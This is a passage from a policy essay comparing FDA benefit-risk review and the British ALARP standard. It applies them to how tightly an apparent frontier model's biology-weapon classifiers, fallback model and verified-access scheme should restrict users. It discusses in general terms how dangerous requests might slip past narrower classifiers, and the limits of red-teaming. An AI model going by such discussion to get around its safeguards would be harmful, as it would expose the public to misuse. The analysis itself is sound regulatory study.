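AI could benefit strangers in the same way. Suppose that giving researchers full access to a model speeds up new treatments, which lowers everyone's yearly risk of death by three in a million, but also raises that risk by one in a million because someone might use the model to start a pandemic. In a country of 100 million people, that means 300 fewer deaths a year from disease and, on average, 100 more from pandemics. Blocking that access would lead to 200 more deaths a year on average, and the people who died for lack of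 a treatment would not have consented to the block either.

The opposing view is that a risk imposed on someone needs a stricter limit than one they choose. A patient who accepts a 1% chance of death to be free of severe pain has decided that the relief is worth the risk. The stranger has made no such decision, may value things differently, and can't withdraw if things go badly, as a trial participant can. The people who decide to release a model also tend to gain from it, so they have a reason to underestimate the harm to others.

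Adding up benefits and harms across people can also justify deaths for the sake of small conveniences. If an hour of saved work counts as a millionth of a life, then saving ten million users an hour each outweighs the deaths of nine strangers. Someone could value those hours and still reject the trade, perhaps because they think only benefits of a similar kind, such as other lives saved, can justify putting a stranger's life at risk.

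The FDA has applied a stricter standard to at least one imposed risk. Farmers give antibiotics to livestock partly to make the animals grow faster, which can breed resistant bacteria that infect people. In 2003, the agency concluded that it lacked full proof of harm but could not call this use safe. It told companies seeking approval for new animal antibiotics to show a "reasonable certainty of no harm to human health", a much more demanding test than showing that the benefits to farms exceed the harm to people. The agency was slow to adopt this standard. It had first announced in 1977 that it intended to withdraw two antibiotics from use in livestock production.

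The reply that strangers also gain is most persuasive when the same people receive both the benefit and the risk. In the example of the 100 million, everyone's overall risk of death falls, so everyone has a good reason to agree. But suppose the new treatments reach only the half of the population with good health care, and lower their risk by six in a million instead of three. The total is still 300 deaths prevented and 100 caused. The other 50 million people face the extra one-in-a-million risk without any benefit, and about 50 of them would be expected to die from it each year. Someone who adds up benefits and harms would see no difference between the two cases, but someone who wants a stricter limit on imposed risk would object much more to the second, and might allow the release only if the treatments reached everyone.

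Having a good reason to accept a risk is also different from agreeing to it. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably save that person's life. Nobody can ask everyone in the world to consent to the risks of a frontier model, so the nearest substitute is a decision by a government that the public can vote out. That would give the people at risk some say, whereas they have none when a developer decides alone. But it would give no say to people in other countries, whom a pandemic would also reach.

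## How does benefit-risk balancing differ from ALARP?

ALARP, the British test for risks that one party imposes on another, comes from a lawsuit over a coal mine.

### The origin of the test

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a widow sued the public body that ran Britain's coal mines. The Board had a legal duty to prevent danger so far as was reasonably practicable. According to HSE, the parties disputed whether the Board could reasonably have prevented any possibility of a rock fall. Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The mine's owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner would escape liability only by showing that the sacrifice was grossly out of proportion to the risk.

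The court also said that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), a guide from an association of British pipeline operators, quotes this part of the judgment. This principle is the basis for making companies spend more per life saved where people are in greater danger.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 uses the same phrase for employers' duties to their workers and to everyone else. In *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990), Lord Jauncey confirmed that courts applying the Act must weigh the likelihood of a danger against the means of removing it, including the cost.

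Lawyers still argue about the word "gross" in the gross disproportion test. *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, in the safety magazine SHP, points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it predates the Act. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, quotes a judge in the UK's highest court who in 2011 called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Nail's law firm had proposed replacing it with a test of plain proportionality. In November 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* recommended almost the same change.

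The UK government had set up the taskforce to get reactors approved faster. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, if possible before the end of 2026. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported in September that only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant headway, and that promised clarifications of risk definitions were over 90 days late. The target for completing the whole programme is the end of 2027, according to *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (World Nuclear News, 2026). Regulators' published guidance still uses the gross disproportion test.

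### Three bands of risk

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) divides risks into three bands. HSE (1988) first drew up the scheme for nuclear power stations, after the inquiry into the Sizewell B plant recommended that it publish tolerable levels of risk. For the yearly risk that an individual will die, the boundaries are roughly these:

| Band | Workers | Members of the public | What HSE expects |
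|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| Tolerable | Between the two limits | Between the two limits | Reduce the risk until it is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

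HSE says the upper limits rarely matter in practice. Even in construction, only about one worker in 21,000 died at work in 1999–2000. Accidents that kill many people at once have a separate limit. At a major industrial site, HSE proposes to treat the risk of an accident that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if the chance of it happening is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this figure on the risk that ministers had judged just tolerable around the industrial plants on Canvey Island. HSE warns that the figure may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam, and a pandemic is even less like an industrial accident.

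"Tolerable" here means that society is willing to live with a risk in return for certain benefits. So benefits influence the scheme, but only in a general way, because nobody has to show that a particular chemical plant does more good than harm. HSE judges the activity as a whole only at the upper limit, where it largely ignores the benefits.

The duty to reduce risk also applies in every band. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains that an unacceptable risk can be ALARP, because there may be no reasonably practicable way to reduce it further. It also explains that a broadly acceptable risk is not ALARP if the operator has overlooked a cheap improvement.

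### How much is "gross"?

HSE's analysts turn the judgment in Edwards into arithmetic with a disproportion factor. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, says that a measure is not worth doing if:

Costs ÷ benefits > disproportion factor

Both sides of the comparison have to be expressed in money. In 2001, HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, or twice that for a death from cancer. The £1 million figure means that an average person would pay about £10 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. HSE does not regard it as the price of a life.

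HSE still refers to the disproportion factors it suggested to the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public, and 10 for high risks to the public. At sites with major hazards, HSE uses a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, for risks that are almost broadly acceptable, and at least 10 for risks that are almost unacceptable. According to a UKOPA presentation (2006), the factor is rarely more than about 30.

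Suppose a £5 million barrier would prevent one death, on average, over the life of a plant. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it because it costs five times what it is worth. Under ALARP, if the barrier protects workers, the operator can probably leave it out, because the cost is more than three times the benefit. If it protects neighbours who face a high risk, the operator has to build it, because the limit rises to 10 times the benefit.

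These factors are rules of thumb that the courts have never endorsed. HSE acknowledges that estimates of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so a cost that looks twice as large as the benefit may not be larger. A factor of 10 therefore partly expresses how much society values safety and partly allows for errors in those estimates.

### Where the two traditions part

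The FDA and EMA judge a whole product, including its precautions. An inspector applying ALARP asks what else the operator could do to reduce the risk, and why the operator shouldn't do it. The operator has to adopt every measure that is reasonably practicable, and HSE will not accept a less protective option just because it is much cheaper.

The two approaches also use different baselines. Drug reviewers compare patients who take the drug with patients who rely on existing treatments. HSE normally compares a site as it is now with the same site plus one more precaution. The site produces its chemicals or electricity in both cases, so most of its benefit cancels out. As a result, HSE can require the same precautions at a very useful plant as at a nearly useless one.

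The choice of starting point matters most when a company wants to remove a precaution. HSE says that relaxing a control should be exceptional, for example when a substance turns out to be far less toxic than thought. But a company that has voluntarily exceeded the required standard may return to it. An AI developer that loosens a classifier could rely on this allowance only if the looser classifier already met the required standard.

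Drug regulators have no equivalent of the disproportion factor. They may be very cautious about irreversible harm, but they compare benefits and risks as they judge them, without applying a multiplier to one side. Even the British government doesn't apply a multiplier everywhere. Its *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends cutting back on safety measures whose benefits don't justify their costs. Under ALARP, a company may have to adopt such a measure anyway.

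Both traditions put the burden of proof on the company. A drug stays off the market unless its maker shows that it does more good than harm, while under ALARP an employer must take a precaution unless it shows that the precaution is not worth having. When the uncertainty is large or the worst accident could kill many people, HSE wants operators to adopt any measure that looks reasonable at first sight.

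If a product is already good enough without a further safeguard, ALARP favours adding the safeguard, but American drug law favours leaving it out because the FDA has to justify restricting access through a REMS.

The FDA can demand further studies after it approves a drug, but the approval test doesn't require the company to keep looking for better precautions. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, however, requires device makers to manage risk throughout a device's life. ALARP also applies for as long as the activity continues. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that calls for AI risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, quotes American guidance on dams under which ALARP applies at any level of risk.

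ALARP is a continuing duty, but it doesn't have to mean that standards keep rising. HSE lists the belief that it does among its "fallacies" about ALARP, and accepts that upgrading old equipment to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable. ONR may accept that an improvement isn't worthwhile if a nuclear facility will definitely close within about ten years.

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce argues that standards have kept rising anyway. Its main example is a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the radiation that a nuclear site in normal operation may give to anyone outside it. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all from natural sources and medical procedures, and one transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. An operator that meets the target is still legally required to do more if it is reasonably practicable.

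This is good evidence that regulators have pursued very small risks, but weaker evidence against the test, because an expensive measure with a negligible benefit should fail it even with a factor of 10. The taskforce largely blames a cautious culture, in which operators are reluctant to defend their position when an inspector challenges it. The burden of proof probably makes this worse, because it can be easier to install another filter than to prove that it would be grossly disproportionate.

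### Four tests

Some simple algebra shows how far these differences can change a decision. Suppose a product has benefit B and risk R, measured in the same units. A safeguard would remove an amount of risk r, take away an amount of benefit b, and cost an amount of money c. There are four ways to judge it:

- **Product approval:** the product passes with the safeguard if B − b > R − r, and without it if B > R.
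- **Net benefit:** adopt the safeguard if r > b + c.
- **Device ratio rule:** adopt the safeguard if b/B ≤ r/R.
- **ALARP:** adopt the safeguard unless b + c > D × r, where D is the disproportion factor.

The ratio rule comes from the European requirement to reduce a device's risks as far as possible without worsening its benefit-risk ratio. A safeguard meets this rule if it removes at least as large a share of the risk as of the benefit. If it reduces the benefit B by b and the risk R by r, the ratio changes from B ÷ R to (B − b) ÷ (R − r), which is no worse when b/B ≤ r/R.

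Regulators don't compute this ratio literally, and the common units are a simplification, because no agreed unit covers pain relief, liver failure and a biologist's lost time. Money appears in only two of the tests. The device rule doesn't clearly allow for cost, and neither the FDA's comparison nor the EMA's includes a product's price.

If the safeguard costs no money, the last three tests differ only in how much benefit they allow to be lost for each unit of risk removed. The limit is one unit under the net benefit test, D units under ALARP, and B ÷ R units under the ratio rule. The ratio rule therefore works like ALARP with a disproportion factor equal to the product's existing benefit-risk ratio.

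### Three cases

In the cases below, c is zero and D is 3.

| | Case 1: low-risk product | Case 2: riskier product | Case 3: product that does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product's benefit (B) and risk (R) | 100 and 10 | 100 and 60 | 100 and 120 |
| Risk removed (r) and benefit lost (b) | 5 and 10 | 6 and 15 | 60 and 10 |
| Benefit minus risk, without the safeguard | 90 | 40 | −20 |
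| Benefit minus risk, with the safeguard | 85 | 31 | 30 |
| Product approval | Passes either way | Passes either way | Passes only with the safeguard |
| Net benefit | Rejects the safeguard | Rejects the safeguard | Requires the safeguard |
| Device ratio rule | Requires it (10% of benefit lost, 50% of risk removed) | Does not require it (15% lost, 10% removed) | Requires it (10% lost, 50% removed) |
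| ALARP | Requires it (10 lost, limit 15) | Requires it (15 lost, limit 18) | Requires it (10 lost, limit 180) |

In cases 1 and 2, the product passes with or without the safeguard, so approval alone gives no reason to add it. Even if a free measure would halve the risk in case 1 without affecting any user, the product would pass without it. Approval doesn't prevent wasteful safeguards either. The case 1 product would still pass with a measure that destroyed 80 units of benefit to remove one unit of risk, leaving a benefit of 20 and a risk of 9. Medical regulators need separate rules about precautions because the approval test doesn't determine which of two acceptable versions of a product is better.

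The safeguard in case 1 fails the net benefit test because users lose twice as much as the public gains. ALARP requires it because the loss is less than three times the gain. The ratio rule is even more demanding here, since it would require the safeguard even if removing five units of risk took away 50 units of benefit.

The ratio rule is strictest for products that are already very good, and it becomes more lenient as a product becomes more dangerous. If the product in case 1 had a risk of 60 instead of 10, the same safeguard would remove only about 8% of the risk but 10% of the benefit, so the rule would no longer require it. ALARP is instead strictest for products that put people in serious danger, because HSE raises the disproportion factor as the risk increases.

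The result in case 2 also depends heavily on the factor D. If D is 2, the limit falls from 18 to 12, and ALARP no longer requires the safeguard. Money can change the result too. If the safeguard in case 1 cost six units, the total sacrifice would be 16, above the limit of 15, so ALARP would not require it, but the ratio rule still would.

All four tests favour the safeguard in case 3. If no safeguard existed for that product, it would fail product approval because its risk of 120 exceeds its benefit of 100. It could still satisfy ALARP, because no measure would be available to reduce the risk further. Only HSE's upper limit on risk could then rule it out, and that limit doesn't depend on whether the product does more harm than good.

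### Does lost use count as a sacrifice?

These ALARP results assume that the sacrifice includes users' lost benefit, which is disputed. The losses that HSE and ONR count fall on the operator. HSE counts productivity losses that result directly from a safety measure, and ONR counts lost profit, such as when a power station has to shut down for the work. ONR excludes sacrifices outside the operator's undertaking, so a nuclear site can't refuse a precaution because of the trouble it would cause a neighbouring company.

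It is even less certain whether ALARP counts the public's loss. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce says that ALARP doesn't explicitly include wider benefits to society, although regulators have sometimes used the word "trouble" to consider them when judging whether a plant should keep running. The Taskforce estimates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year, a benefit regulators can't consider in individual decisions. The UK government plans to let the Office for Nuclear Regulation consider climate, national security and economic growth, but the change would apply only to nuclear regulation.

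If users' losses don't count, the sacrifice in case 1 falls from 10 to zero. ALARP still requires the safeguard, and would do so however much benefit users lost. It would require even a version that removed 99 of the 100 units of benefit, and the product would then fail approval because its risk of 5 would exceed its remaining benefit of 1.

Counting only the developer's lost revenue gives a result in between. Suppose the developer loses one unit of revenue for every five units that users lose. The sacrifice in case 1 is then 2, and ALARP would require the safeguard unless users lost more than 75 units.

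Losing some uses of AI can endanger people, as when a safeguard delays a medicine. When a precaution moves risk from one group to another, HSE subtracts the added risk from the precaution's benefit. For example, if a chemical works replaces a large tank with drums, its neighbours are safer, but the workers who change the drums face a new danger, which HSE subtracts from the benefit of the change. If all 10 units of lost benefit in case 1 were harm to patients, the safeguard would remove 5 units of risk and create 10. ALARP would not require it, whatever the disproportion factor, because it would make people less safe overall.

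This rule covers only risks that the operator controls. HSE says a railway company need not consider whether higher fares would push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous, although the government could properly consider it. A patient whose treatment arrives late because a biologist got a weaker answer is probably more like the passenger who drives than like the worker who changes the drums.

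## Does the medical model suit decisions to weaken a frontier AI model?

The FDA's framework weighs a product's benefits against its risks, so it clearly counts a poorer answer to a biologist as a loss. It is unclear whether ALARP would count that as a sacrifice. Filling in the FDA's framework for Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards is a good way to test how well it suits AI.

### An FDA-style assessment of Fable 5

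The product to assess is Fable 5 with its biology safeguards, and the users are the general public. The grid below follows the FDA's layout, except that uncertainty and controls have their own rows. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which also cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes.

| | Evidence | A reviewer's likely conclusion |
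|---|---|---|
| Need | Patients and students have everyday questions; researchers want help with drug design, virology and toxicology | Modest for most users, great for some researchers |
| Alternatives | Opus 5, the fallback model; other companies' models; textbooks and specialised software | Good enough for coursework, probably not for difficult research |
| Benefit | The model outperforms experts on some highly complex biology tasks | Possibly very large, but mostly in the fields that the safeguards restrict |
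| Risk | The model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon | Severe and irreversible, with most of the harm falling on outsiders |
| Uncertainty | Nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack, or how much good the blocked research would do | Large for the benefit, larger for the risk |
| Controls | Classifiers, the fallback model, and verified access for professionals | Essential, but they could be broad or narrow |

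On this evidence, a reviewer would probably refuse to approve Fable 5 without any biology safeguards and approve it with strong ones. But a product can pass with several different sets of safeguards, and Anthropic has tried three:

| | Near-total block (from June) | Narrower block (from August) | Narrower block plus verified access (from September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the stronger model | Almost nobody who asks about biology | Most people with everyday questions, and clinicians for more of their work | The same people, plus approved researchers |
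| Who loses most | Researchers, though students and patients lose too | Professional researchers | Researchers without approval |
| Added risk | None (the starting point) | Dangerous requests that look like everyday questions | Misuse by an approved researcher, or by someone with a stolen account |
| Biggest unknown | What the lost answers were worth | How many more dangerous requests get through | How well the vetting works |

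Anthropic says it verified that the retrained August classifier would still generally trigger on harmful requests and dual-use research. It has published the fall in false positives, but not how many dangerous requests either version misses. An FDA reviewer would want that second figure. For the hypothetical blood test, the FDA knew how many cancers the test missed as well as how many biopsies it spared.

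Verified access relies on information about who is asking, which a classifier doesn't have. To develop captopril, a blood pressure drug, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A pharmacologist and a poisoner could ask for help with this in the same words, so a classifier that reads only the request can't reliably tell them apart. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research*, applicants to the company's programme must have a verifiable identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission.

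OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, and it limits special access to select institutions that have service agreements with it. This resembles the FDA's practice of limiting an implant to specially trained surgeons. But an approved scientist may have bad intentions, and a well-intentioned scientist may not belong to a suitable institution.

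The row on alternatives can go out of date within months. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos scored 85.1% on a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, and that Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. One test can't show that such a small gap is typical, but if it is, researchers with unrestricted access to Opus 5.5 would lose little by not having Mythos, and keeping it from them would do very little to protect the public. Anthropic also includes Opus models in its verification programme for life scientists, which suggests that researchers without approval don't get the full use of Opus either.

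### A break-even calculation

The near-total block is better than the narrower one only if its extra protection is worth the extra loss. The example below uses invented figures, except for the 85%, which comes from Anthropic.

Suppose the near-total block diverts 1,000,000 legitimate biology requests a month to the weaker model. The narrower block frees 85% of them, or 850,000. If each diverted request costs the user $2 of value on average, the near-total block costs users $1.7 million a month more than the narrower one. If a biological catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, the near-total block pays for itself when:

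Reduction in the monthly probability of catastrophe ≥ $1.7 million ÷ $1 trillion = 1.7 in a million

If users' losses count as a sacrifice, ALARP with a disproportion factor of 3 would require the block at a smaller reduction, about 0.57 in a million. If the true reduction were one in a million, ALARP would require it even though the block would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test.

The result depends heavily on the invented values:

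| Value lost per request | Damage from a catastrophe | Break-even reduction per month | With a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $1 trillion | 1.7 in a million | 0.57 in a million |
| 5 cents | $1 trillion | 0.04 in a million | 0.014 in a million |
| $20 | $1 trillion | 17 in a million | 5.7 in a million |
| $2 | $10 trillion | 0.17 in a million | 0.057 in a million |

The five-cent row may be the most accurate for the August update, which mainly unblocked everyday questions. At that value, the near-total block would be worth keeping if it prevented one catastrophe in about 24 million months.

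The same method works for verified access. Suppose it restores 50,000 of the 150,000 requests that the narrower block still diverts, and that each is worth $60 to a professional researcher. The gain is $3 million a month, nearly twice that of the narrower block, although verified access restores only one-seventeenth as many requests. Verified access would then be worth offering if it raised the monthly probability of catastrophe by less than 3 in a million, or by less than 1 in a million under ALARP.

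### Why nobody can measure the difference

Experience can't reveal differences this small. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the monthly probability of a catastrophe is below 1.7 in a million would take about 1.8 million months without one, or nearly 150,000 years.

Analysts could instead estimate the reduction in parts:

Reduction = serious attempts per month × share that only the near-total block would stop × chance that such an attempt would otherwise succeed

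With one attempt a year, a share of 1 in 100 and a chance of 1 in 500 (all invented), the reduction is 1 in 600,000, or about 1.7 in a million, almost exactly the break-even point. If each of these guesses is three times too low, the true reduction is 45 in a million, and the near-total block is easily worth keeping. If each is three times too high, it is about 0.06 in a million, and even ALARP would not require the block. Errors this large would be unsurprising, since HSE accepts that estimates for ordinary industrial accidents can be wrong by a factor of ten.

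Testers could ask experts to play the attacker against each classifier in turn, then use the results to roughly estimate the share of attempts that only the broader block would stop. Intelligence agencies may know something about the number of attempts. The chance of success depends partly on how much the model helps attackers, and there is little evidence on that.

In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, outside reviewers agree with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably can't replace the rare expertise needed for a novel weapon. But they note that this finding relies heavily on subjective grading by possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. They estimate that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the result may understate its abilities. Anthropic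 also disclosed no outside assessment of this risk. Tests like these can help establish whether a model has crossed a broad threshold, but they can't detect a one-in-a-million difference between two classifiers.

Some decisions don't require that precision. If the August classifier catches every dangerous request that the old one caught, the narrower block adds no risk and is better regardless of how much a request is worth. Anthropic could support that claim by running both classifiers on the same set of dangerous requests and publishing how many each one missed. The result wouldn't be conclusive, because attackers adapt, but it would be much better evidence than any guess at the probability of a pandemic. Verified access is harder to judge because it deliberately gives people the dangerous capability.

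### What fits and what doesn't

A developer that fills in the medical model's benefit row has to state which users lose what when a safeguard weakens an AI model. Without that row, a safety team could treat blocking a capability as having no downside, because the losses fall on people outside the company.

The medical model also allows separate decisions for separate uses, as when a regulator approves a drug for one disease and refuses it for another. Fable is allowed to explain a lab result but not to help with virology, and Anthropic can defend each decision without showing that Fable is safe in general.

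Another advantage is that controls can change as evidence comes in. Anthropic narrowed its biology block within about two months, whereas the FDA took a decade to end the clozapine programme. But users complain about false positives within hours, while a developer may never learn that a dangerous request got through. A developer that revises its safeguards whenever new evidence appears will therefore mostly see reasons to loosen them, even if the looser version is more dangerous.

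A frontier model has no single indication, the medical term for the condition a product is meant to treat. It writes poems, debugs software and designs proteins, and one conversation can move between these tasks. Someone who asks for help with a slow program may be using that program to analyse virus genomes. Classifiers sort requests by subject, which gives a developer something like a list of approved uses, but the boundaries between subjects are much less clear than those between diseases.

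Frontier models also change too quickly for a slow review. Anthropic released three versions of Fable in the five months to November 2026. Between the second and third versions, the matching Mythos model's score on the protein-design test rose from 79.1% to 85.1%. A year-long study of what researchers lost on Fable 5 would finish after most of them had stopped using it.

### What FDA-style approval depends on

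In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) consider whether governments could license frontier models as they license drugs. Under this approach, called approval regulation, a company must test a product before releasing it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow the release. Companies test more thoroughly when they need permission, because the regulator usually sets a higher bar than they would set for themselves. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so they want to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one.

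Carpenter and Ezell argue that this system depends on conditions that frontier AI may not meet. A drug is an identifiable molecule, so regulators can combine the experiences of thousands of patients who took it. An AI model can change after its release, when other companies train it further or connect it to new tools. Regulators then have to decide whether the changed model is a new product and whether the earlier test results still apply. An AI model can also be dangerous before a company applies for approval, because a thief could copy and use it, whereas a failed drug usually sits harmlessly on a shelf.

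Drug regulators also know roughly what can go wrong. Liver damage, for example, is a familiar side effect with established tests and statistics. With AI, people may be able to list the possible disasters but not assign probabilities to them, a situation known as Knightian uncertainty. They may not even be able to complete the list. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, mostly covers dangers somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

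Enforcement is difficult even for drugs. Companies had promised 85 further studies of drugs approved in 2008, but five years later they had completed only 26. American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and AI developers face far less oversight than banks do. Some developers might also work in secret or move to countries with weaker rules, although data-centre operators might notice the largest training runs because of the computing power they need.

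Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval regulation could work for AI. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect medicines and remove them from sale. Scandals and advances in pharmacology and statistics helped bring about review before sale in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. AI regulators could likewise start with lighter measures, such as registration and incident reports, and learn from them while researchers develop better tests. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that regulators who learn from experience may learn too late if the first serious incident is a catastrophe.

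Much of this analysis concerns licensing, which is only one way to use benefit-risk assessment. A developer could fill in the FDA's grid voluntarily, and doing so would still have a point even if secret laboratories existed abroad. Altered models are also less of a problem for Fable, because Anthropic keeps the weights and other companies can only build tools around it. But the inability to measure the risks undermines any version of the method, as the break-even calculation showed. Carpenter and Ezell rank this problem and enforcement among the greatest obstacles.

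### Should benefits wait for better measurement?

In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss risk tiers, categories of risk that each have safeguards assigned in advance. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) report that the assessment should include a model's benefits. A risk manager might first determine the model's tier, then consider whether its benefits justify releasing it with fewer safeguards than the tier normally requires.

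But Caputo and colleagues would postpone this second step and have the standard focus on harm until the measurements improve. They consider the science of measuring AI risk immature and expect benefits to be even harder to measure, because benefits are often indirect and spread across the economy. AI will probably contribute to medical breakthroughs, for instance, but nobody can say how likely a particular model is to help cure cancer. It is also unclear how to compare a rise in national income, or a fall in loneliness, with deaths from a terrorist attack.

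People tend to ignore what they don't measure, and Caputo and colleagues partly concede this when they say the benefits lost by stopping a release "would otherwise be neglected". They also accept poor measurements of risk more readily than poor measurements of benefit. When a harm can't be quantified, they recommend describing representative scenarios. Risk managers could do the same for benefits, for example by describing what a vaccine laboratory could do in a year with the full model and with the fallback.

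There is a good argument for waiting, though. Developers and their customers already have strong reasons to talk about benefits, while the potential victims of a pandemic have no comparable advocate. An official benefit estimate that nobody can check could become a way to excuse almost any risk. A company could claim a 1% chance of curing cancer, which could outweigh a great many expected deaths, and a regulator would find it very hard to disprove the claim.

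The case for waiting is much weaker when the decision is whether to restrict a model that is already on sale. The total benefit of Fable is unknowable, but researchers can measure part of the loss from its safeguards by comparing it with Mythos. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. The average gap is small, but the loss in biology could still be large, so a useful study would report the gap for each field. Researchers could begin that study now, without estimating how likely AI is to cure cancer.

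### Who should decide?

Developers have most of the evidence on lost benefit. They can see which requests trigger a fallback, which customers leave, and how much better the stronger model's answers are. They also profit from the decision, so they have an incentive to publish a fall in false positives but not a rise in missed attacks. Competition makes this worse. Caputo and colleagues warn that the pressure to cut corners will be greatest for the most capable models, which also carry the most risk.

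*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, compares nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four industries, government agencies define acceptable risk and companies have to show that they meet the standard. AI developers, however, were setting their own limits, and governments could test models only if developers let them. Behrens and Özcan call this an inversion of normal practice.

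The report describes AI policy as of late 2024, and governments have become more active since. But even under the EU's voluntary code, developers define their own risk tiers, so the criticism still largely holds.

The four industries also differ in how their regulators treat a product's benefits. American nuclear operators must keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year, and aircraft makers must keep critical system failures below one in a billion flight hours. These limits do not vary with how useful a reactor or aircraft is. Behrens and Özcan describe regulators weighing each product's benefits against its risks only in medicine. A reactor accident can kill people who never chose to live with the risk, as an engineered pandemic would. The comparison therefore supports a fixed limit for catastrophic risks, whatever method regulators use for smaller ones.

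Government decisions can also go badly wrong. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, argues that an FDA for AI would invite political interference and let established companies gain influence over their regulator. It considers retaliation against disfavoured companies a particular danger because AI models produce speech. Yet it considers American practice in 2026 worse in some ways than the system it opposes. When the government forced Fable 5 offline in June, it had no public standard for what made a model too dangerous and no established appeal process. Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the restrictions lifted.

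Cato notes that a formal system established by Congress would at least require published reasons and opportunities for criticism and appeal. It wants Congress to create a regime limited to significant risks, with legal checks on the regulator. Drug regulation already has the features Cato finds missing, so this is a concession from an organisation that calls FDA-style approval "deeply flawed". Cato exaggerates when it says that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous, since Anthropic later described the technique that prompted the order. But a company's account of an order against it can't replace the government's own reasons, which officials could give without publishing instructions for getting past the safeguards.

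Caputo and colleagues argue that governments and public deliberation, rather than companies, should settle how much risk society accepts. In one arrangement they describe, a developer still chooses its own safeguards, as long as they bring the risk down to that level, and auditors check the result. The developer then has a commercial reason to find the safeguard that least reduces the model's usefulness, and it can replace a clumsy classifier without waiting months for permission. In another arrangement, a regulator requires particular safeguards regardless of cost. Caputo and colleagues think this might be better while the science is young, or if regulators don't trust developers to balance cost and risk.

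Under the first arrangement, the regulator would need a testable limit. "No more than one in a million a month" would be useless, but a maximum share of dangerous test requests that get past the classifier might work. The regulator would also have to watch for excessive blocking, because a developer could meet any such limit by refusing every biology question. The developer has little commercial incentive to avoid this if the people who lose most are a few academic biologists who bring in little revenue.

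In either arrangement, neither side has all the necessary information, because governments know more about who might attempt an attack and developers know more about what their users lose. Drug regulators address a similar gap by requiring companies to submit their trial data, but a legal duty to disclose doesn't guarantee honesty. Behrens and Özcan note that Boeing withheld critical information about an automated flight-control feature from regulators and pilots before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed more than 300 people. An AI regulator that relied on a developer's summary of its fallback rates would also depend on the developer's honesty, unless it could inspect the underlying records and commission its own tests.
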